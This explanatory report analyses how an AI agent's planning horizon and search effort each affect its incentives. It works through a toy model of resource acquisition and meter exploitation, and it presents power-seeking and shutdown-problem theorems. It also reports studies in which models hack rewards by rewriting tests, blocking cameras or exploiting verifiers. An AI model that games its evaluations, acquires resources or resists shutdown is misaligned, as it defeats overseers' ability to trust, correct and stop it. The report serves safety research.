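# Planning horizon and search effort as separate dimensions of agent optimization

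## What planning horizon and search effort mean

An agent that chooses its actions by their consequences can optimize harder in two ways, by counting consequences further into the future or by examining more options before it chooses. In chess, a player who considers every reply her opponent could make to her next move, but looks no further, can miss a trap that closes on move four. A player who follows one promising line for ten moves and examines nothing else can miss a simple capture on move one.

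AI safety researchers have a particular reason to distinguish planning horizon from search effort. They worry that a capable agent, whatever its goal, may find it useful to acquire resources, avoid shutdown or tamper with the evaluation of its own work. Whether a long horizon or heavy search gives an agent reason to do these things matters for how engineers design it. They could build an agent that searches heavily but considers only the next few moments, or one that pursues distant results with hardly any search, and it is not obvious which is safer. No known study varies the two dimensions independently and also measures resource acquisition. The available evidence comes from calculations, theorems, experiments on one dimension at a time and incidents with real agents, so it is important to identify which dimension each piece of evidence concerns.

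### Agents, rewards and incentives

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical signal. An agent is a system that observes its situation and acts on it. At each time step, the agent takes one action, and the environment responds with a new situation, called a state, and a number, called the reward. The reward defines success. The designer of a chess program would normally give +1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including capturing a queen. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on states. It can be as simple as a lookup table or involve a long computation, which includes any search the agent does.

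An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring something about because it helps with a further goal. A cleaning robot gets no reward for a full battery, but it cannot clean with an empty one, so a robot that maximizes cleaning has a reason to visit the charger. Such incentives become worrying when the useful thing is money, access to other computers or the agent's own continued operation. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) list acquiring resources, proliferating and avoiding shutdown as the behaviours they fear from advanced systems with the wrong goals. Power-seeking is a general term for these behaviours, and means choosing actions that keep or widen the range of goals the agent could later achieve. The benefit of such an action normally comes later, so the agent's planning horizon matters.

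Tampering with evaluation belongs to a related category, reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the stated measure through behaviour the designers did not want. Ngo and colleagues describe a case where human supervisors rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Reward hacking is single-step if one action is enough and multi-step if several are jointly needed. A coding agent that writes a program to print the expected test output hacks its reward in one step. An agent that first gets permission to edit the tests and later edits them needs two steps, and getting permission earns no reward by itself.

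### Three meanings of "horizon"

In this report, "planning horizon" means how far into the future consequences count in an agent's choice. The term covers three narrower quantities, and an agent can have a large value of one and a small value of another.

The objective horizon is the span of future reward that the agent's objective counts. A designer can set it with a hard cutoff: reward up to step m counts, and nothing after step m does. More often designers use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 by which they multiply reward for each step of delay. The quantity the agent maximizes, its return, is then

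G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the present action, R₂ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0 only the present step counts. An agent of that sort, or one with a very short cutoff, is a myopic agent.

If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its discounted return is 1/(1 - γ). This number is the rough horizon of a discounted objective, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives a more concrete interpretation, in which discounting suits a process that ends with probability 1 - γ at any step, such as the operation of a robot that may break down. Such a process also lasts 1/(1 - γ) steps on average.

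Discounting still gives some weight to rewards beyond the rough span. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. For a discount factor γ, this is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.9, the first 10 steps carry only about 65% of the weight, and it takes 44 steps to cover 99%. A large enough reward beyond the rough span can therefore still change a decision. For example, a reward of 1,000 that arrives after 50 steps is worth about 5 today, enough to outweigh an immediate reward of 4, whereas a hard cutoff at 10 steps would value it at zero. The choice between discounting and a hard cutoff therefore matters to anyone who hopes to remove an agent's interest in distant power by shortening its horizon.

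Lengthening an agent's horizon can change its choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two branches, one of which yields rewards of 0, then 50, then -50. The discounted return of this branch is 50γ - 50γ², which is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 again at γ = 0.9. The agent takes the branch only at intermediate values of γ, because a low γ shrinks the gain and a high γ leaves the loss nearly as large as the gain.

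The discount factor an agent plans with can differ from the one its designers use to evaluate it. *POMRL* (2022) treats the two as separate numbers and looks for the planning value that gives the best results under the evaluation value. When the agent has little data about its environment, the best planning value is lower than the evaluation value, because long plans tend to overfit to chance patterns in the data. As the data grow, the best planning horizon lengthens. Designers with long-run aims may therefore have a practical reason to give an agent a short horizon at first and lengthen it later.

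Lookahead depth is the number of future steps the agent explicitly simulates before acting. The two chess players differ in lookahead depth but have the same objective horizon, because both play for a checkmate that may be forty moves away. Giving one of them a shorter objective horizon would require changing her goal, for example by paying her only for the pieces she captures in the next two moves.

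Alexander Turner, who has proved theorems about when optimal agents seek power, distinguished the two in a forum exchange with a reader who had conflated them. Turner used "farsightedness" to mean the discount factor, and his theorems assume an agent that computes the best possible policy for whatever discount factor it has. The reader had in mind an agent that can plan only among states within k steps of its current state. Turner agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for this second kind of agent. An agent that values distant rewards but cannot see a route to them does well to keep its options open. Reducing the lookahead depth may therefore leave the agent's reason for seeking power in place and change only how the agent acts on it.

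The third meaning comes from training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to make actions that lead to reward more likely. The optimization horizon is the number of steps over which training passes later reward back to an earlier action. If it is one step, training never reinforces an action because of a later reward. This limits only the foresight that reward training would itself produce. A language model may already have learned to plan from human text, and designers can restore foresight by other means. *MONA* (2025), for example, rewards each action according to an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness.

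For a textbook agent, the objective horizon is a number in the code, and the optimization horizon usually follows from it. Nobody writes down the objective of a finished large language model. Engineers know how far back they passed the reward during training, but they must infer from the model's behaviour how far ahead it plans.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely quoted series called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. This differs from all of the concepts above.

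### Measuring search effort

Search effort is how much computation the agent uses to generate and compare options. It includes search breadth, the number of alternatives the agent compares at one decision. Researchers measure search effort in several units, none of which captures all of it.

The simplest unit of search effort is the candidate. In best-of-N, a common procedure with language models, the system draws N candidate answers and keeps the one that scores highest, so N measures the effort. But a hundred candidates that differ only in wording amount to less search than ten distinct plans. The count also doesn't measure the length of each candidate, which may be one action or a plan of forty steps. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent, PlaNet, that at each step generates many sequences of actions over a fixed number of future steps, predicts where each sequence would lead, and estimates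 its total reward. The number of sequences and their length are separate settings, so a report that gave only the number would show how widely PlaNet searched but not how far ahead it looked.

Programs that play games usually search a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a possible move, and researchers measure search effort by counting the nodes. This count doesn't separate depth from breadth, since a thousand nodes can form a wide, shallow tree or a narrow, deep one. It also doesn't reflect how much computation each node takes or how well the program evaluates it, although one program may score a position with a little arithmetic and another with a large neural network. Finally, it leaves out the knowledge used to choose which nodes to visit.

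Search effort in language models is usually measured in reasoning tokens, the word fragments a model produces before its final answer. A model may use them to compare options, but also to restate the problem or check a sum, so a long reasoning trace does not necessarily contain a wide search. Complete traces are also not always available, because proprietary models return summaries that omit intermediate steps. For this reason, *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), which reconstructs search trees from what models write while they play a board game, covers only models with complete traces.

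### Why the two dimensions move together

Suppose an agent has b options at every step and simulates every possible sequence of d steps. There are b sequences of one step, b × b of two steps, and b^d of d steps. The agent has to evaluate the end point of each d-step sequence, which is a leaf of the search tree. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, it can therefore look 3 steps ahead if it has 10 options per step, or about 10 steps ahead if it has 2.

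| Options per step | Depth from 1,000 evaluations | Depth from 1,000,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10 steps | about 20 steps |
| 10 | 3 steps | 6 steps |
| 30 | about 2 steps | about 4 steps |
| 100 | between 1 and 2 steps | 3 steps |

Within a fixed budget, searching deeper means searching less broadly. A larger budget allows more of both, but depth grows slowly. In every row, a thousandfold increase in budget only doubles the depth.

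In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated how long a computer would take to choose a move by exhaustive search. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities and three moves by each side give a billion. At a millionth of a second per evaluation, which he thought very optimistic, a machine would need more than 16 minutes for each move, and it would still play weakly because it searched only three moves ahead. He called this method type A. His type B strategy discards most moves early and follows forceful ones, such as checks and captures, until the position settles. Strong human players also search this way. Shannon cites an experiment by Adriaan de Groot in which a master, thinking aloud, examined 16 variations and 44 positions, some more than four moves deep. According to Shannon, world champions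 could at best construct combinations 15 or 20 moves deep, along very few lines.

So an agent can look further ahead by considering fewer options. If it has to simulate the future and has no good rule for discarding options, looking far ahead takes heavy search. A long objective horizon then requires heavy search too, because an objective that counts a reward at step 50 is of little use if the agent can't find the actions that lead there. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives the worst case. If exactly one sequence of actions leads to a reward, an agent with A actions and T steps may have to try almost all of the A^T sequences before it finds the right one.

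The link between planning horizon and search effort makes experiments harder to interpret. When researchers give an agent more computation and its behaviour changes, the agent may have compared more options, looked further ahead or done both. Unless the researchers held depth fixed, they cannot attribute the change to search breadth alone.

### How a short look can serve a distant goal

In the worst case, an agent can learn about a state only by simulating what follows it. Most good agents can simulate less because they have a value function, which assigns to each state the total reward the agent can expect from there onward. If the value function is accurate, the agent need only look one step ahead and choose the move with the highest sum of immediate reward and next-state value. Its choices will be optimal over the whole span that the value function covers, because the values already include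 the later rewards.

Shannon's example is Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. A short calculation on the pile sizes, written in binary, shows whether a position is won or lost, so a machine can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Engineers had already built such a machine. Chess has no known formula like this, so Shannon proposed an approximate score based on material, pawn structure and the mobility of the pieces. He wanted the score to capture advantages that would last beyond any sequence of moves the machine could calculate.

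Neural networks have since taken this much further. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a team at Google DeepMind used the chess engine Stockfish to score 15 billion moves and trained networks to predict the scores. The largest networks reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, without explicit search during play. BT4, the network examined in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), uses neither explicit search nor a value function. Its policy network proposes a move directly in a single pass. It won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100. That is a small sample, but the paper also credits the policy network with grandmaster strength.

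In both cases, the search was done earlier. The Stockfish scores took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing on one machine, and BT4 comes from a family of networks that learned by playing against themselves with tree search. Counting only the nodes searched when either network chooses a move would put its search effort at almost nothing and leave out this earlier computation. The two networks show that an agent can pursue a distant goal with very little search when it acts. But chess gives them no money to gather and no off switch to guard, so they don't show whether such an agent would pick up instrumental habits along the way.

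Random playouts can partly replace a value function. The algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues analyse tries every sequence of k actions, finishes each one with m random continuations to the end of the episode, and picks the first action of the sequence with the best average. They combine the two numbers into the effective horizon, k + log_A(m), where A is the number of available actions. This measures how much search a task requires, not the span of the objective. When all reward comes at the end of an episode, k = 1 can still suffice, because the random continuations reach the end. In about two-thirds of the 155 standard test environments they checked, which include many Atari games, an agent would act optimally by taking, at each step, the action with the best average result under random play afterwards. For the first 50 steps of the game Freeway, the worst-case formula gives more than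 10^25 steps of experience, but two standard learning algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. All these environments are deterministic, which makes them easier than most real-world tasks.

An agent can also combine heavy search with a short horizon. A designer could set PlaNet's sequences to a length of one and generate a million of them, or run best-of-N with a very large N on a single question. Whether the objective then ends with the present action depends on the scorer. If the score measures only the present action or answer, the horizon is short. If the scorer is a value function, or a person asked which answer will turn out best in a year, the agent still selects for distant results even though it simulates nothing beyond the present step, and generating more candidates strengthens that selection.

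## The four combinations in a worked example

The small model below varies planning horizon and search effort independently. All its numbers are assumed rather than measured from any real system, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

An agent earns a reward of 1 per step for doing its job. It can also do two things its designers don't want. It can acquire a resource, such as a second computer, which takes 3 steps without reward and then doubles its reward for work to 2 per step. Or it can exploit the meter that records its work, which takes one step and earns 5 instead of 1.

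### When acquisition pays

Suppose the agent counts reward over the next H steps and nothing after that. Ordinary work earns H. Acquisition earns 2 in each of the H - 3 steps that remain after the investment, so it pays if

2(H - 3) > H, which means H > 6.

At H = 5, acquisition earns 4 and ordinary work earns 5, so the agent keeps working. At H = 20, acquisition earns 34 and ordinary work earns 20. If the 5-step window moves forward with the agent, the agent never acquires the resource, even in a job that lasts for years, because acquisition earns less than ordinary work within every window.

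With a discount factor and an endless job, ordinary work is worth 1/(1 - γ). Acquisition doubles this stream but delays it by 3 steps, so it is worth 2γ³/(1 - γ). Acquisition is better if 2γ³ > 1, which means γ above about 0.794. The rough horizon at this threshold is only 4.9 steps, shorter than the 6-step cutoff, because discounting still gives some weight to the doubled output after step 6. If a designer replaced a 5-step cutoff with γ = 0.8, which has a rough horizon of 5 steps, an agent that had declined the resource would now acquire it.

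Both thresholds depend on how long the resource takes to acquire and how much it raises output. If acquisition takes c steps and multiplies output by m, it increases total output when H exceeds mc/(m - 1). A resource that raised output tenfold after 3 steps would be worth acquiring at any H above 3.3, so the 5-step agent would acquire it. One that raised output by only 10% would need a horizon of more than 33 steps. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) derives a similar condition for an agent that can either work on its present task or produce resources for later ones. The savings over H future tasks must cover the initial work, the work of switching over and the upkeep. In the worked example, an upkeep of 0.5 per step would raise the threshold from 6 steps to 9.

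If the resource has no downside and works immediately, it is worth acquiring at every horizon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more generally that extra options cannot lower the best expected value an agent can attain, provided the old options stay available without added penalty. The paper adds that acquiring real resources may take time or provoke responses that reduce their value. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive only for resources whose benefits take time to arrive. An agent that considers only one step still has a reason to use a password left in a file if it helps with that step.

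The exploit yields 5 instead of 1 in the current step, so the agent gains from it even at H = 1 or γ = 0. Shortening the horizon therefore cannot remove the incentive to use it.

### What the agent finds

An agent can adopt only the changes it finds. Suppose it draws N candidate changes to its plan at each decision. Of all candidates, 5% are the acquisition, 0.1% are the exploit and the rest make no difference. The agent adopts every change it finds that raises its counted reward.

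If a change makes up a share p of candidates, one draw misses it with probability 1 - p, and N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 - p)^N. The agent therefore finds the change with probability

1 - (1 - p)^N.

The same formula gives the chance that a language model solves a problem at least once in N attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) checked it against data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. On each one, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts.

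In this example, light search uses N = 10 and heavy search uses N = 1,000. The larger number is realistic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a single AlphaEvolve run that generated and evaluated about 2,500 candidates. AlphaEvolve is a system that uses language models to write and improve programs.

| Agent | Finds acquisition | Adopts acquisition | Finds and adopts exploit |
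|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, light search (H = 5, N = 10) | 40% | 0% | 1% |
| Short horizon, heavy search (H = 5, N = 1,000) | nearly 100% | 0% | 63% |
| Long horizon, light search (H = 20, N = 10) | 40% | 40% | 1% |
| Long horizon, heavy search (H = 20, N = 1,000) | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

Acquisition requires a horizon long enough to make it worthwhile and enough search to find it. The short-horizon agent with heavy search almost always finds the acquisition but rejects it. The exploit depends only on search, so for a given level of search, the last column is the same at both horizons.

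The two dimensions separate this cleanly only because the agent in the model learns the value of each candidate without having to simulate it.

### Which mixed agent does less harm

Short horizon with light search is the safest combination in the table, and long horizon with heavy search is the most dangerous. The order of the other two depends on how harmful each behaviour is. Let A be the harm from an acquisition and E the harm from an exploit. The expected harm per decision is

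- 0.632E for the short-horizon agent with heavy search
- 0.401A + 0.010E for the long-horizon agent with light search.

The first is smaller if 0.622E < 0.401A, that is, if E is less than about 0.64A. If the two behaviours are equally harmful, the short-horizon agent with heavy search is the worse choice. But it is the better choice if, for example, the exploit inflates a productivity figure while the acquisition gives the agent administrator access that its operators would struggle to revoke. If the meter is a safety test and the exploit lets a dangerous product pass, E could easily exceed A.

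The threshold is sensitive to how often the agent thinks of acquiring resources. If acquisitions make up 0.1% of candidates, as the exploit does, the long-horizon agent with light search finds one only 1% of the time. The threshold then drops to about 0.016, so the short-horizon agent with heavy search is safer only if the exploit is less than about one-sixtieth as harmful as the acquisition.

| Share of candidates that are acquisitions | Long horizon, light search adopts acquisition | Short horizon, heavy search is safer if E/A is below |
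|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.016 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.15 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 89% | 1.4 |

With the exploit's share fixed at 0.1%, the threshold can't rise above about 1.6, its value when the long-horizon agent always finds the acquisition.

### Light search over many decisions

These figures are for a single decision. An agent that draws 10 candidates at each of 100 decisions draws 1,000 in total, so the chance that all of them miss the exploit is 0.999^1,000, the same as for one decision with N = 1,000. After 100 decisions, the agent with light search therefore has a 63% chance of having found the exploit, and it has almost certainly found the acquisition.

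The agent tends to find the acquisition much sooner than the exploit. With 10 draws per decision, the chance that it has found the acquisition is 64% after two decisions and over 99% after ten. The chance that it has found the exploit reaches 50% after about 70 decisions. A cap on search per decision delays both discoveries, but it lowers the overall chance of discovery only if the deployment is short or the operators close the opportunity first.

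A long deployment also changes the comparison between the mixed agents. Suppose each makes 100 decisions and each kind of harm counts only once, as it would if the agent permanently altered the meter. The short-horizon agent with heavy search is almost certain to adopt the exploit. The long-horizon agent with light search is almost certain to adopt the acquisition and has a 63% chance of also adopting the exploit. The threshold rises from 0.64 to about 2.7. If acquisitions make up 0.1% of candidates, it rises from 0.016 to about 1.7. Over a long enough deployment, both agents adopt the exploit and only the long-horizon agent also acquires the resource, so the short horizon is safer however harmful the exploit is.

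The opposite happens if the agent has to find the exploit again each time and causes new harm each time. Over 100 decisions, the short-horizon agent with heavy search would use the exploit about 63 times, and the long-horizon agent with light search would use it about once. If the acquisition still causes harm only once, the threshold falls to about 0.016.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to deployed language models. If query i produces a bad output with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 minus the product of the (1 - pᵢ) terms. In the paper's experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, this chance could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed. Small tests can therefore miss rare behaviour. In the worked example, a test of ten decisions with N =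 10 would miss the exploit about 90% of the time. To forecast such behaviour, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how likely a Claude model was to pick power-seeking answers under different system prompts, though only on synthetic multiple-choice questions.

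### Assumptions that real agents may break

The formula assumes independent draws, which is close to correct for repeated sampling from one language model on one problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, with a correlation of about 0.0007.

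Evolutionary search breaks the assumption. AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that score well and asks a language model to vary them, so a program that partly exploits the scorer can lead to variants that exploit it more fully. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes running AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because verifiers checked a global condition, such as positivity, only at discrete points. In such a search, the chance of finding an exploit may grow faster than the formula predicts.

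The model also gives every situation the same p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that success rates vary widely between problems, and Bay and Yearick prove that putting the average rate into the formula overstates the chance of success when they do. In a simple example from *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), half of all problems have p = 0 and half have p = 1. Two draws then succeed on 50% of problems, but the formula gives 75% with the average rate of 0.5.

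In the worked example, suppose only one job in ten has an exploitable meter, and the exploit makes up 1% of candidates in those jobs. The average is still 0.1%. Light search still finds the exploit about 1% of the time, but heavy search finds it only 10% of the time instead of 63%, because nine jobs in ten have no exploit. The threshold rises from 0.64 to about 4.4, which favours the short-horizon agent with heavy search. But this variation does not protect an agent that moves between jobs. An agent that made a single decision with N = 10 in each of 100 different jobs would have a 62% chance of finding at least one exploit, compared with 10% for an agent that drew all 1,000 candidates in one job.

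The example also assumes that agents score candidates correctly, but an agent may find a profitable change and fail to recognise it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* accounts for this by multiplying the chance of finding a good candidate by the chance of then selecting it. The second factor is probably lower for the acquisition than for the exploit, because the acquisition's return is delayed while the exploit's is immediate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that the step-by-step reasoning of language model agents amounts to a greedy policy, which fails when early actions have delayed consequences. If the long-horizon agent recognised only half the acquisitions it found, it would adopt one 20% of the time under light search, and the threshold would fall to 0.32.

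The agent in the model also adopts every profitable change, whereas best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring candidate. At H = 20, the acquisition gains 14 over ordinary work and the exploit gains 4, so a long-horizon agent using best-of-N with heavy search would nearly always choose the acquisition over the exploit at that decision. The short-horizon agent would still choose the exploit whenever it found it.

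Finally, the model holds the proposal rates fixed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 language models exploited shortcuts in tasks such as log analysis and data processing, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. Two DeepSeek models had the same architecture and initial training, but the one whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning had a rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for the other. These rates are the share of scored attempts in which a language model used an exploit, not the share of candidates it considered, so they can't simply replace the assumed 0.1%. If an exploit did make up 13.9% of candidates, it would appear in 78% of decisions with only 10 draws.

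The rate also depends on the task. Thaman found equal or higher rates in all 13 models on harder versions of the same tasks with the same shortcuts available. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests models on 21 games with planted loopholes, concludes that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another.

Training can change the rate far more than this. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions to an arithmetic game, about 1.2% of which involved cheating, such as rewriting the test. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning with a reward that counted cheating as success. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on over 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same training. If an agent proposes the exploit 96% of the time, one draw is nearly always enough to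 find it, so limiting N gives almost no protection.

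## What formal results say about horizon

The worked example covers one goal, and its thresholds depend on the assumed numbers, but theorems can cover many goals at once. The best-known theorems on power-seeking concern an agent that follows the best possible policy for its goal, and several show how that policy depends on the discount factor.

### Power as average achievable reward

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that maximizes its discounted return in a world with finitely many states, each with its own reward. The final version, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), also allows actions with random results. Both leave the reward function unspecified, because the aim is to learn what agents with many different goals have in common.

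To measure the power of a state, they imagine handing the agent a random goal. They draw a reward for every state, work out the return of the best policy from the state in question, and average over all possible draws. Then they subtract the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescale:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 - γ)/γ × (average best return from s - average reward of a single state)

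The weights on future steps, γ, γ², γ³, …, add up to γ/(1 - γ). Dividing the discounted sum of future rewards by that total gives an average reward per future step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state with only one possible future, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can choose which of two states to spend the rest of time in, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

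Having to wait for options reduces a state's power. Turner and colleagues compare a state that offers two permanent destinations immediately with a state that offers three after a one-step wait. The second state's power is (1 - γ)/2 + 3γ/4, where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds the first state's power of 2/3 only if γ is above 2/3. If the wait lasted ten steps, γ would have to be above 0.96. An agent's horizon can therefore determine which of two states gives it more power.

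### What holds at every discount factor

Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads through a hall to one room, where the agent must stay. The right path leads through a hall of the same length to a choice of two rooms. If a reward function makes left the better choice, we can swap the rewards of the two halls, and swap the reward of the left room with that of one right room. The right path then offers everything the left path offered before, so right becomes the better choice. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right. But because of the extra room, some reward functions favour right both before and after the swap.

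Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. They prove that, for every discount factor from 0 to 1, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. The left path and its copy on the right reach matching states at the same time, so discounting shrinks the rewards on both equally. The result matches the worked example, where a resource that worked immediately and had no downside was worth acquiring at every horizon.

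The theorem applies only when the futures open to the agent after one action include a full copy of the futures open after the other, with the same timing. Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy. Shutdown often fails this condition because an agent that switches itself off reaches its final state at once, while the other states it could settle in may be many steps away.

### What holds as the discount factor approaches 1

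For shutdown, Turner and colleagues therefore turn to γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future. Delay doesn't lower this average, so only where the agent ends up matters. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent can otherwise reach many lasting states, at least one of them is better than shutdown under most goals. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

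The 2019 version includes a small world in which shutdown is one of eleven states where the agent can settle. When γ is close enough to 1, ten in eleven reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, however many steps that takes.

A short calculation fills in the discount factors below 1. Let rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the agent choose between switching itself off and walking down a corridor of L steps to ten rooms, one of which it then stays in. The corridor states pay 1/2 on average and the best of the ten rooms pays 10/11 on average. For a uniform reward, the chance that the off state pays less than some value v is simply v. The share of reward functions that favour the corridor is therefore

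1/2 × (1 - γ^L) + 10/11 × γ^L.

| Discount factor | Favour a 1-step corridor over shutdown | Favour a 10-step corridor over shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 87% |
| close to 1 | 91% | 91% |

Lowering γ to 0.5 shortens the agent's horizon and removes almost all of its general tendency to avoid shutdown when it faces the 10-step corridor. For half of all goals, the agent still prefers the corridor because the first few states there happen to give more reward than being off.

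In the final version, Turner and colleagues prove that power changes continuously just below γ = 1, so an action that strictly gains power at γ = 1 also gains it at discount factors close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether such actions also tend to be optimal at those discount factors.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Its model contains no other agents, and the paper acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. Optimal agents also do not always head for the most powerful state. Power is an average over goals, so a state can be powerful because it has very high value for a few goals, even if going elsewhere is better for most goals.

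### How the best policy changes with the discount factor

The results so far compare many goals, but three states are enough to show how the horizon can reverse an agent's choice under a single goal. In the Working state, the agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step and can stay indefinitely. It can also move to Building, which gives no reward and leads one step later to Expanded, where the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

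The reward for the present step is the same either way. Without it, staying in Working is worth 0.6γ/(1 - γ) and moving is worth γ²/(1 - γ), so the agent moves if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, staying is worth 0.6 and moving is worth 0.5, while at γ = 0.9, the values are 5.4 and 8.1.

In the 2019 version, Turner and colleagues show that some reward function makes the best policy depend on γ exactly when the agent can face a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. They also prove that, in a world with n states, the better of two paths can change at most 2n - 2 times as γ varies, or four times in this example. For any one goal, the best policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, but no single discount factor is high enough for every goal. If Working gave a reward of 0.999 instead of 0.6, the agent would stay there until γ passed 0.999.

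The same paper connects these reversals to power-seeking. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, an action can be optimal for more goals than its alternatives only in worlds where the best policy can change with γ. At γ = 0, no action has this advantage, because the agent goes to the neighbouring state with the highest reward, and each neighbour is equally likely to be that state.

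In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) hold the reward function fixed, vary how actions lead from one state to another, and consider the set of policies that are optimal in at least one case. Reward in their setting depends on the action as well as the state, so when the discount factor γ is 0, the only policy in the set, barring ties, is the one that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, the set can gain policies but never loses any.

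Any policy that is best in some world at a low discount factor γ is also best in some world at a higher one. Suppose a policy is best in some world at γ = 0.5. Build a second world with the same rewards, where each action works as before with probability 5/9 and otherwise the agent jumps to a random state, whatever it did. At γ = 0.9, the original consequences of an action get a weight of 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5, the same as in the first world. The random jump adds an equal amount to the value of every action, so the same policy is still best.

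A shorter horizon leaves fewer policies that could be optimal, which reduces the ways to overfit when data are scarce. The excluded policies give up immediate reward for more later, for example by spending time acquiring a resource. But having fewer policies doesn't make the remaining ones safe. If disabling a monitor gives the highest immediate reward, the only policy left at γ = 0 disables it.

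### Patience and the shutdown button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, works with an agent's preferences instead of a reward function, so his theorems also cover agents that don't maximize a discounted sum. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. For example, the chance of a press might be 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one.

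His First Theorem links preference to action. An agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will try to cause one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, counts six assumptions behind this:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
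- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the prospect it likes better.
- Shifting probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- It predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them.
- It doesn't care about interfering with the button as such, only about what follows.

The Second Theorem suggests that the preferences needed for the First Theorem will be common. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other.

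According to the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices early on to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. Thornley states this in the introduction of the published article. The abstract of the preprint, *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), has a similar sentence, which the published abstract omits. The published abstract is also more cautious about the theorems as a whole, replacing the preprint's "show" with "suggest" in the claim that agents will often interfere with the button.

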